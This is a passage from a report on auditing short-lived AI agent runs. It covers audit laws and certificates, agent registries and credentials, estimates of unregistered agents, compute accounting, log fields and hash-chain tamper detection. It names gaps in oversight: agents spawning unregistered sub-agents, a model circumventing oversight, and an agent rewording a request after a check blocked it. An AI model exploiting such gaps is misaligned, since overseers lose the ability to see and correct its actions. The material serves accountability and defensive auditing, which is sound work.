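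An auditor could still obtain records of individual runs through the framework, which must describe how the developer manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If a developer wrote in its framework that it logs every internal agent and keeps the transcripts for a year, the law would require it to do so. The auditor could then ask for the transcript of a ten-minute run from four months earlier, because the law grants access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. A developer that violates its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

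The drawback is that a developer can reduce its exposure by promising less. It has to cover internal use, but it could describe its monitoring in general terms without committing to a storage period. The auditor has to follow generally accepted auditing standards and could criticise the developer for keeping too little evidence, but that would be a weaker finding than a breach of a fixed legal minimum.

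To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying or note-taking. If the auditor cannot take copies and the developer deletes the originals, next year's auditor cannot recheck the evidence.

Developers also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summary covers the developer's own assessments and need not list agent instances or describe what they did.

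The first audits will probably reveal little about earlier runs. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an audit that month could not test whether an agent that ran in September 2027 complied with it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also regulate developers of advanced models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments, governance frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports as the usual obligations under such laws. These obligations concern company practices and models, and neither California nor New York requires an annual independent audit, as Illinois does. If a ten-minute run caused a reportable incident, the developer would have to report it, but an uneventful run could disappear without anyone outside the company having a right to examine it.

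Two California bills have focused on who checks AI systems. The 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers' models, while AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. These proposals could make certifiers and auditors more trustworthy, but an enrolled auditor still can't read a transcript that the operator has deleted.

### What certificates cover

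Companies also hire auditors voluntarily, often because customers want proof of good security. Gomez and colleagues note that frontier AI developers publish security credentials such as ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports. They found little evidence that outside assurance covers company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks.

In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a service company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, much like a snapshot review. A Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. Type II is closer to what an auditor of short-lived agents needs, but the accountant tests controls, and SOC 2 sets no general minimum time for keeping records of an agent's run.

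The wholesaler's approval rule for bank details is one such control. For a Type II report, the accountant could sample the changes made during the period and look for their approvals. The sample could include the agent's change on 18 August if the payment system recorded it and the control was within the report's scope. A period from 1 July to 31 December would include the agent's run, but one covering only the three months before the auditor's visit on 18 December would start too late to include it.

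ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. The auditor examines the management system, meaning the organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures, and checks selected records for evidence that people follow them. Under one of the standard's controls, an organisation should enable event logging at least while an AI system is in use. The organisation decides how long to keep the logs, so a certified company could have a documented policy of deleting them after thirty days.

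AIUC-1, a newer standard written for AI agents, comes closer to requiring a record of each run. It requires logs of a system's actions and outputs, partly to support incident investigations and audits. An agent that runs for only ten minutes should therefore leave a useful record. An auditor can't tell from the certificate alone whether that record will still exist after four months, so they also have to check the operator's deletion settings.

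Gomez and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which a company's internal auditors test the systems around a model in live use, including whether the logs capture the relevant interactions. They expect the results to stay valid for longer than results from testing the model itself, because logging and access controls change more slowly than models do. An auditor could start a harmless agent that runs for ten minutes, wait four months and ask the operator for its record.

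### The ten-minute agent under each regime

The table assumes the agent was retired four months before the audit. The retention column covers records of runs, not audit reports or other paperwork.

| Regime | What the auditor or authority examines | Audit interval | Minimum retention | Can the auditor examine the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The AI system and its logs | None in the logging articles | Six months, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if the system logged the run and no exemption applies |
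| EU code of practice, Commitment 8 | The provider's risk management | None | None | Only if the provider kept a record |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's practices | One year, from 2028 | None | Only if the developer kept a record, for example because its framework required it |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | The developer's practices and models | No independent audit | None | No right to examine it through an audit |
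| SOC 2 Type I | Controls on one date | The company's choice | None | No |
| SOC 2 Type II | Controls over a period | Usually one year | None | Only if the run falls within the period and scope, and a record remains |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system | At most one year | None | Only if the company's own policy kept the log |

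## Registering every instance and checking that none is missing

An auditor has to know that the wholesaler's ten-minute agent ran before asking for its record. That takes a *registry*, a list of all instances with their start times, end times, parents and owners. An operator can build one fairly easily if its software adds an entry whenever an instance starts. Showing that the list is complete is harder, because the auditor has to look for instances that aren't on it.

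### Registering a run from start to finish

Suppose the wholesaler had a registry on 18 August. When the clerk asks about the invoice at 14:02, the software that launches agents first sends the registry a start request with the clerk's name, the task and the deployment version. The registry assigns an identifier that no other instance has. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier in two parts. One part is the same for every instance of a system and changes if the underlying model changes, while the other belongs to a single instance. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare instances to the numbered processes on a computer. Computers reuse process numbers, but a registry shouldn't reuse identifiers, because an auditor could then confuse a run in August with one in July.

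The registry then records who is responsible for the run and what the agent may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists many details to register, including the owner, the creation time, the model, the permitted tools, the memory the agent can use and whether it may start sub-agents. The owner isn't always the person who asked for the work. Chan, Wei and colleagues point out that a manager who reviews an agent's actions, or the company itself, may share responsibility with the employee who used it. They compare the link between an agent and a legal person to a car's licence plate, and add that the person's identity need not be public. Ni and Liu (2026) discuss how to extend an existing internet scheme for identifying software so that it ties an agent's identity to its owner's.

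The agent receives a *credential*, the digital proof of identity that it presents to the ledger or the payment system, only at this point. The Coalition for Secure AI says in *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) that older access systems assume long-lived human accounts, so it proposes a short-lived identity for each agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of best practices by engineers at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, recommends that operators issue credentials at runtime, each with an explicit expiry time. Before issuing a credential, the service can check what software the agent is running and where. The credential stays in the software around the model, where the model can't access it, so a forged message can't make the model reveal it.

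At 14:06 the agent needs a sub-agent to help with the mail archive, and the launcher repeats these steps for it. The new entry names the first agent as the parent and lists the same owner. The sub-agent's permissions should be no wider than its parent's, or an agent could escape its limits by starting a sub-agent. The sub-agent also needs its own credential. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that an agent can't transfer, which would stop the parent from lending its own to the sub-agent.

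When an instance ends, the registry records the time and the reason, such as a finished task, a cancellation by the user, a time limit or a crash. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for software that manages agents, similarly requires termination to leave a final state and evidence. The recorded reason helps an auditor decide where to look, since a run an operator stopped by hand probably deserves more attention than one that finished normally.

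The two entries might look like this.

| Field | First agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | invoices-v12:0418 | mail-v3:0419 |
| Parent | None (started for the clerk) | invoices-v12:0418 |
| Owner | Head of accounts | Head of accounts |
| Permissions | Read the ledger, search the mail archive, edit orders and supplier details, start sub-agents | Search the mail archive |
| Start | 14:02 | 14:06 |
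| Credential expires | 14:32 | 14:16 |
| End | 14:12, task finished | 14:07, task finished |

The first agent's credential would still work for twenty minutes after the agent had ended. Someone who stole it could use it at 14:25, and the payment system would attribute the change to an agent that no longer existed. The wholesaler can avoid this by cancelling the credential at 14:12, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists task completion as a reason to cancel. Kasselman and colleagues regard very short credential lifetimes as an alternative, because the operator then doesn't have to tell every system that a credential has become invalid.

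An auditor reading these entries on 30 September could learn that an instance with permission to edit supplier details ran for ten minutes on 18 August, but would need the transcript to find out whether it used that permission.

### No registration, no credential

Registration becomes binding when an instance can't get a credential without a registry entry. An unregistered agent can still start, but it can't open the ledger, search the mail archive or change a supplier's bank details. If registration were only a policy, busy staff and anyone with something to hide would skip it.

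*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) applies a similar idea to deployments on Amazon's AgentCore. Usually, a company evaluates an agent, decides whether to use it, and only then registers it to record the decision. In the paper's design, the agent is first registered as a draft, and the registry controls whether it can be approved and published. A deployment might go through this process once a month with people involved. The firm that starts 10,000 instances a day would have to register one about every nine seconds, which only software can do.

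The rule works only if agents have no other way to open the ledger. Many companies give their software an API key, which works like a password and usually stays valid until someone changes it. If the ledger accepts such a key, any agent with the key can use the ledger without registering. Kasselman and colleagues call these keys an "antipattern" for agents, because they are typically long-lived and do not show who is using them. The wholesaler would have to withdraw its keys before the rule had much effect. An auditor can test the rule by starting a harmless unregistered agent and trying to open the ledger with it. The auditor should also ask for a list of every key and account that still works without registration.

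The rule is also limited to systems the operator controls. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The wholesaler can enforce registration in its own systems. On a platform it shares with suppliers, it needs their agreement, and on the open internet it can do little to make others register their agents.

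Strict enforcement may not be desirable for online services. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest that these services ask for identifiers when agents move large sums or contact people. But they think services should still admit agents without identifiers, perhaps with limits on how many requests they can make. One of their concerns is privacy, because records of an agent's activity could reveal who its user is. A company has a stronger case for refusing unregistered agents access to its own payment system, although its registry will also show which clerk made each request.

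No settled standard yet requires a separate entry for every run. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. The draft gives each agent exactly one identifier, so an agent that runs once a day could keep the same identifier for all 92 of its runs in a quarter. *The Agent Operating System* separates an agent's lasting identity from its running instance, and a registry for auditors needs to record both.

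The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public in February whether the details that identify an agent should change with each task or stay fixed. Their proposed project covers agents inside companies but not external agents from untrusted sources. On its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the institute's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, describes the project as a potential one and asks for feedback on its scope.

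### Where registration breaks down

Companies often give many agents the same account for administrative convenience. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes platforms where customers create an agent for each chat channel, code repository or project. The person who creates the agent usually can't issue credentials for the other software it needs. Waiting for an administrator each time would be slow, so the administrator issues one credential that every agent uses. If forty of the wholesaler's agents share an account in the accounting software, the software's log will show that the account changed an entry but not which agent did it.

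Carleton works at Anthropic but presents the draft as exploratory and not as the company's position. The draft proposes a way to bypass the administrator. The accounting software would be set up once to trust the agent platform, and would then accept any agent for which the platform signs a statement, even one it had no record of. Each agent would have its own identifier, so the log would show which one acted. But the accounting software would have no information about whether the platform had made a proper registry entry before signing. The rule about credentials would therefore depend entirely on the platform, and an auditor would have to test it there.

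Agents on personal machines can avoid the rule completely. Kalyanasundaram (2026) points out in *Designing IAM for AI Agents* that agents running as browser extensions have broad permissions but no identity of their own, so systems that manage access can't see them. Suppose a clerk installs an extension that reads invoices on screen and fills in forms. The clerk has already logged in to the payment system, so the extension needs no credential, and the system records its changes as the clerk's. An agent that someone builds in a no-code tool and connects to a mailbox with their own password causes the same problem. These unregistered agents probably do much the same work as registered ones.

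A registry can miss sub-agents. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write in *Visibility into AI Agents* that there are no methods for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent, and that an agent could do so simply by calling a copy of itself through an API. If the copies use their parent's credential, twenty instances may appear in the registry as one. An operator can make a registered launcher the only approved way to start a sub-agent, but an agent that can write code and reach a model provider over the internet may be able to bypass it. The provider may not notice the sub-agent either. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who combines two hosted instances into a third system on the user's own machine, which the companies hosting the two instances can't detect.

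A crash leaves a different gap, because the instance stops without an end record. If the wholesaler's server had lost power at 14:08, on 30 September the registry would still list the first agent as running. A common remedy is for each instance to send a signal every minute. When several signals in a row fail to arrive, the registry closes the entry and records lost contact as the reason. The end time is then accurate only to within a few minutes, which is good enough for most audits.

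However, a crash doesn't always end a run. In *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across clouds and devices, a run keeps its record when a new worker (the process doing the computing) takes over from one that failed. The system identifies each attempt separately. Registering every attempt as a new instance would overcount runs, and recording only the final attempt would lose the time of the crash.

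The other companies whose software the agent used may never learn that it has ended. In Carleton's scheme, the platform retires an agent by ceasing to sign statements for it, but doesn't notify other services that the identifier is permanently out of use. The agent's access can continue until its last statement and the access token obtained with it have both expired. The statement in Carleton's example is valid for five minutes, so if the token lasts an hour, a retired agent could keep its access for up to 65 minutes, more than six times the life of the wholesaler's agent.

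### Comparing the registry with other lists

A registry's *completeness* is the share of the instances that ran that it lists. To test it, an auditor has to start with evidence from outside the registry and check that each instance found there has an entry. Picking fifty registry entries and checking that each has a matching log would show that those entries are genuine, but it could not reveal a missing one.

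The payment system's log is a good place for the wholesaler's auditor to start. The auditor can list every change to a supplier's bank details since July and ask which person or agent made each one. A change by an agent with no registry entry is a serious finding, even if the auditor never learns how many other agents are missing. Working back from these changes also focuses the audit where an unregistered agent could do the most damage. This method won't uncover agents that only read data, and changes made by a browser extension will look like the clerk's.

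Broader checks compare the whole registry with a separate count.

| Source | What the auditor compares | Which agents it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials issued | Identifiers that received a credential | Those using a shared account or a person's login |
| Model gateway | Identifiers attached to requests to the model | Those that contact a model provider directly |
| Compute or model bills | Total use against the use that registered runs explain | Small numbers of agents, and those on someone else's bill |
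| Network logs | Connections to model providers | Those outside the company's network |

Credential records are the easiest to obtain. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, describes existing systems that can distinguish thousands of simultaneous instances of the same configuration without anyone enrolling each one. The auditor has to count identifiers rather than credentials, because an agent that runs for thirty days and renews its credential hourly will receive 720. The main weakness of these records is that they will omit the same agents as the registry if the issuing service gives credentials only to registered agents. The two lists could then match perfectly even if hundreds of unregistered agents were working through a shared account.

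A *model gateway* is a server through which a company sends all its requests to language models. It's more independent of the registry, because an unregistered agent still needs a model. But the gateway has to record an instance identifier with each request. Otherwise the auditor will have the problem Anthropic described with its public API, where it couldn't reliably group requests into sessions. Kasselman and colleagues would require audit logs to include the agent's identifier, the time and a number that links related requests, which is roughly what an auditor needs to match the lists.

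Network logs can reveal traffic that avoids the gateway. If a computer in the warehouse contacted a model provider directly 300 times on 18 August, someone there was probably using an unregistered tool. The log won't show whether the traffic came from one agent, thirty agents or an employee using a chatbot, so someone has to ask the warehouse staff.

Mismatches often have innocent causes. A run that started at 23:58 may fall on different days in the two lists, and a run that moved to a new worker may appear twice in one of them. The auditor should resolve these mismatches before calling any instance unregistered, and should keep those that nobody can explain.

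### Compute accounting

An agent that avoids the registry and the gateway still needs chips to run its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the most advanced AI developers, therefore includes *compute accounting* among the auditor's tools. The paper defines this as systematically tracking the use of computing power to verify that a company used it as described and to reduce uncertainty about significant undisclosed runs. A company that can't account for its compute may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

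The term appeared earlier in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which applies it to estimating how much compute a cloud provider's customer consumes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula based on usage records:

Compute = peak speed of a chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. If 100 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, run for an hour at 40% utilisation, they perform 1.44 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. The auditor compares this total with the compute that the company's declared work should have needed. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), declared uses would ideally account for 100% of the total.

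In practice they rarely will. If utilisation in the example was really 42%, the total is 5% higher than the auditor thinks. An honest company's declared figures can also be far off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A company might declare a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which would leave a third of the compute unexplained even though the company hid no work.

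These methods were developed mainly for large training runs, which are far bigger than agent instances. Suppose the firm with 10,000 starts a day spends $200,000 a quarter on models, and a typical ten-minute agent costs 20 cents. If the auditor can explain the bill to within 5%, the remaining $10,000 could pay for 50,000 unregistered agents. The auditor could therefore detect a large hidden operation this way, but couldn't confirm that every instance is registered.

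An auditor also can't easily divide the total compute between instances. *Governing Through the Cloud* explains that compute accounting measures how much computing took place, and that identifying the kind of work requires a separate method. Chan, Wei and colleagues add that a single chip may process requests from several instances together, so an auditor can't separate the instances by looking at the hardware alone. A company could also spread its work over several cloud providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers share information to detect this, as banks do to detect fraud.

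Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and expect auditors at the lower levels to take most claims about compute on trust. At the third level, compute accounting should reveal major training runs that a company hasn't disclosed. Only the fourth level aims to detect relatively small hidden jobs, including those that only run a model, as an agent does. In January 2026 they judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible, though they thought the fourth might become possible in late 2027 with enough investment. For now, an auditor looking for missing agents will usually learn more from a gateway list than from a compute bill.

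### Estimating how many are in neither list

A gateway list can also help to estimate how many instances nobody recorded. Suppose a firm's registry lists 9,000 instances for one day. A separate team runs a model gateway that handles only part of the firm's traffic, and the gateway's list for the same day has 2,000 instances. When the auditor matches the identifiers, 1,800 appear in both lists.

The registry therefore includes 1,800 of the gateway's 2,000 instances, or 90%. If it includes the same share of all the firm's instances, its 9,000 entries are 90% of the total, so about 10,000 instances ran. In general, if the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ instances and share *m*, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

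| | In the gateway list | Not in the gateway list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the registry | 1,800 | 7,200 | 9,000 |
| Not in the registry | 200 | 800 (estimated) | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Together, the lists contain 9,200 different instances, which leaves about 800 in neither. The auditor can investigate the 200 that are only in the gateway list, because each has an identifier and a time. The auditor cannot investigate the 800 in neither list, because the only evidence of them is an estimate.

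This method is called *capture-recapture*. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch has marks. Because these lists are long, chance has little effect on the estimate. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 67 and a 95% range of roughly 9,870 to 10,130.

That range assumes the auditor has matched the lists correctly. If 100 of the 1,800 true matches fail, perhaps because a crashed run came back with a new identifier, the overlap falls to 1,700 and the estimate rises to about 10,590, leaving the auditor to look for nearly 600 agents that never existed. Both lists also have to cover the same day and count the same thing, so the auditor must decide beforehand whether sub-agents and restarted runs are separate entries.

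### Agents that escape both lists

The calculation also assumes that being in one list makes an instance no more or less likely to be in the other. This is unlikely to hold for agents, because someone who runs an agent on a personal laptop will often both skip the registry and connect directly to a model provider. If 3,000 such agents ran that day and none appeared in either list, the auditor would have the same three numbers and would still estimate 10,000 when 13,000 had run.

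The estimate is too low even if a few of the laptop agents appear. Suppose another firm runs 10,000 agents on its own servers and 2,000 on personal machines, with these results.

| | Really ran | In the registry | In the gateway list | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company servers | 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Personal machines | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 12,000 | 9,200 | 2,100 | 1,810 |

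The auditor sees only the totals of the two lists and their overlap, and estimates the total number of agents as 9,200 × 2,100 / 1,810, or about 10,670. This implies that about 1,180 agents are in neither list, less than half the true figure of 2,510.

The error arises because the gateway list consists mostly of server agents, which also tend to register. The registry includes 86% of the agents in the gateway list but only 77% of all agents, so checking it against the gateway list makes the registry look more complete than it is. Let *p* be the share of all *N* instances that are in the registry and *q* the share in the gateway list. If the two are unrelated, the share in both is *pq*. If the same agents tend to be missing from both, that share is larger, say *pq* + *c*, and the estimate of *N* comes to about *N* × *pq* / (*pq* + *c*), which is less than *N*.

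The estimate would be too high if a firm let registered agents contact the model provider directly and sent mainly unregistered ones through the gateway, because the overlap would be unusually small. But people who avoid one control often avoid others, so an auditor should generally treat the estimate as a minimum.

To correct this, the auditor can estimate each group separately. In the example, the estimates are 9,000 × 2,000 / 1,800 = 10,000 for server agents and 200 × 100 / 10 = 2,000 for laptop agents, which add up to the true total. But the auditor needs to know which kind of machine each listed agent ran on, and the laptop estimate rests on only ten matches, so its 95% range is wide, about 850 to 3,150.

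A third list can show whether the first two tend to miss the same agents. The auditor could use network logs or employees' expense claims for AI subscriptions, which come from a department that doesn't help run the registry. If the registry includes 90% of the agents in the gateway list but only 40% of those the auditor traces from expense claims, the figure of 10,000 is too low. Adding more lists won't help with an agent that can't appear in any of them, such as a free browser extension that a clerk runs at home under a personal login.

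## Logging what an instance did and keeping the record after it ends

The wholesaler's registry shows that the agent ran on 18 August, but only a record of its actions can show whether it broke the rule on bank details. The auditor can't observe the run again to fill in a missing detail. The wholesaler therefore has to decide what to log before the agent starts, and how long to keep the record without knowing which runs will matter.

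### What a verdict needs

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, divide an audit verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well the record is protected. Each part depends on a different property of the record. They call these properties dimensions and propose two metrics for each.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
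|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide; time from a violation until the record can reveal it |
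| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Strength of protection, on a four-level scale; time needed to verify it |

A log can score well on the share of actions it covers but badly on the detail it records for each. Suppose the wholesaler's agent took eight relevant actions and the log records only the name of the tool used for each. If an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct an action, such as the tool, its arguments, the result and the time, the log covers 100% of the actions but has only 25% of the necessary fields. An auditor could tell that the agent edited a supplier's details, but not which supplier or what it entered.

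The same action can look innocent or suspicious depending on what came before it. An agent might have tried to change an account, been stopped by a check, reworded its request and succeeded the second time. A log of only successful actions would show one ordinary edit. Nian and colleagues find that agent tools rarely record retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs as separate phases. They concede that their metric can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and suggest that systems may have to log the start and end of each phase.

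To show who is responsible for an action, the record should link it back through every agent involved to the person who asked for the work. The registry's parent and owner fields provide much of this information if the log uses the same identifiers.

An operator can set a minimum for most of these metrics and call a run auditable if it meets them all. The paper gives no guidance on how high the minimums should be, so a company could set them very low and still claim that its agents are auditable.

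### How one missing field can block a verdict

The wholesaler's rule is that no software may change bank details without a person's approval. Nian and colleagues call this a *structural* rule because a program could check it from recorded fields without interpreting any text. The check has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell.

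Let *F* be the set of fields that the rule requires, and *R* the set of fields that the record preserves across all the steps that could help to decide it. The rule is decidable only if every field in *F* is also in *R*. If the wholesaler's software never logs who approved a change, *R* lacks a field in *F*, so the check returns "undecidable" for every change of bank details. More log entries in the same format wouldn't help. An auditor can find such gaps by comparing the log's format with the company's rules before reading any transcripts.

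Adding an "approved: yes" field may not be enough. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) works through a hypothetical case in which an agent emails documents for a firm. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before it is sent, through a permission that names the recipient and the file. The auditor has logs from the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway.

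For one email, the three logs agree. The server's log shows that a named user approved the recipient and the file, and the gateway's log shows that the same file went to the same recipient four seconds later. For a second email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window, and the server's log has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this email violated the policy. For a third, a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour, so the auditor can't tell whether the email violated the policy.

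The second email is enough to contradict the firm's claim that a person approves every email, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the records include every email and that a person approved each one.

At the wholesaler, the clerk might have clicked "Confirm" at 14:10 while thinking only of the corrected order. A useful approval field would therefore contain the approver's identity, the time and the exact account number, and a system other than the agent would write it. It should also record whether a person or software gave the approval. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) tested a prototype for running groups of agents. A script approved every request that would normally go to a person, and the logs identified those approvals as scripted. Without that label, an auditor could easily mistake them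 for human decisions. Even with all this information, the field couldn't show whether the clerk understood what the change meant.

### Which fields to log

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for each action. For the change of bank details, they might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intent | Proposed edit: supplier 2207, new account ending 4471 |
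| Policy evaluation | Bank details rule, version 3: refer to a person |
| Human approval | None |
| Execution | The edit exactly as the payment system received it |
| Effects | Account ending 9036 replaced by account ending 4471 |
| Context provenance | Fingerprint of the email that the agent relied on; live system, not a test copy |
| Code provenance | Versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | No parent agent; started for the clerk |

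An auditor could conclude from this entry that the agent had broken the rule. The entry records intent and execution separately because a fault in a tool could turn a correct proposal into a wrong action. The fingerprint identifies the email but doesn't contain its text, so the wholesaler also has to keep the email.

The model's reasoning is deliberately left out of the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that its form varies between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers may forbid customers to log it. An auditor doesn't need the reasoning to decide whether a person approved the change. But it could help show whether the agent had noticed that the email looked suspicious, so an operator that can lawfully keep it has some reason to.

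Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one synthetic incident, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry. The paper's team planted the incident and wrote the queries, so a real investigation would probably be harder.

Auditors who visit many companies would benefit from common field names. OpenTelemetry is a project that sets shared formats for the data that software produces about its own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model and the amount of text processed. In April 2026 the conventions still had "Development" status. Recording the system instructions and the messages to the model is opt-in, so a company could follow the conventions and have a record of the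 ten-minute run that omits the email and the agent's instructions.

The agent identifier in OpenTelemetry's example belongs to a reusable assistant, so an auditor would need the conversation identifier to find a single run. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, a company newsletter, points out that the agent fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it. Zhao and colleagues note that the minimum audit log fields in the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft on agent authentication include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields could show that the agent edited supplier 2207 without showing the new account number.

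### Writing the record before the instance ends

A log isn't reliable evidence if the agent it describes, or an attacker who has hijacked that agent, can edit it. A log stored in the agent's temporary environment is also lost when that environment is deleted, so the recorder should run elsewhere. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, puts recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and the delegation of tasks. Agents can't control these recorders and can do very little without passing at least one of them.

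Logging software often holds events in memory and sends them in batches every few seconds to save network traffic. If a process stops suddenly, the last batch is lost. For the wholesaler's ninety-second sub-agent, that batch might contain the email that explains the whole case. An orderly shutdown therefore ends with a *flush*, which sends any remaining events, and the launcher should wait for the log server to confirm receipt before removing the instance.

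A flush can't help if the server loses power. It is safer to send each proposed action to the log server before carrying it out, and to send the result afterwards. A crash between the two would leave an entry with no result, and the auditor could check the payment system to see whether the change went through.

Nian and colleagues measured the delay this approach adds, using Aegis, a tool some of them had developed. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the operator's rules, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also writes a signed entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice. Calls referred to a person would take much longer. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in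 a curated set, and wrongly stopped about 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

The delay doesn't seem to justify leaving out such records, but many public projects may lack even the security that trustworthy records depend on. Nian and colleagues report that their static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, produced 617 security findings in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

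This evidence about logging is indirect because the scan didn't test whether an auditor could reconstruct a run. The inference is that a system with weak security is unlikely to produce records an auditor can trust. The number of real flaws is uncertain. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, automatic triage classified 615 of the 680 initial findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad permissions. All six projects are open source, so the scan reveals little about what large companies do in private.

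### When the log is missing

Sometimes a run leaves behind only the text it produced. Nian and colleagues tested whether an auditor could still work out which agent wrote which part. Their method, much like a watermark, slightly adjusts each model's word choices as it writes, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with the keys can later look for these patterns in the text.

The tests used groups of four to six agents that passed work along a chain, through a central agent or down a tree. The method attributed between 82% and 87% of the tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, to the right agent. It also recovered much of the order in which the agents had contributed. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, accuracy fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. That is still too low to justify assigning blame.

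The method could help the wholesaler establish that the sub-agent had written a misleading summary. It could not show whether anyone had approved the new account, because an approval leaves no pattern in the text. The operator also has to install the method before the run, and could simply set up a log at that point instead.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

An auditor who has the log on 30 September still needs to know whether anyone has changed it since 18 August. A common protection uses *hashes*, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different hash. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the wholesaler's log, with invented and much shortened hashes.

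| Entry | Event | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:07: sub-agent reports the email | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | 14:10: account changed to one ending 4471 | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | 14:12: agent ends | 7c20 | e95b |

Suppose an employee later alters entry 2 so that it gives the old account number, ending 9036. The hash of entry 2 becomes d81e, but entry 3 still contains the original hash, 7c20. An auditor who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch and know that someone has tampered with the log.

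A careful forger would also update entry 3, so that it contains d81e and has a new hash, 52ba. No later entry refers to entry 3, so the forged chain is now consistent. The auditor can detect the forgery only with a copy of the original final hash, e95b, from before the edit. Bindschaedler and colleagues found the same weak point when they edited one entry at a time at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The plain chain exposed nine of the ten edits but missed the one to the final entry.

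The full design groups events into batches, hashes each batch, and publishes the hashes on a public blockchain at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. This suits companies that distrust each other and can't agree on a third party to hold the hashes. The wholesaler already has an auditor, so it could email the auditor the latest hash every evening instead.

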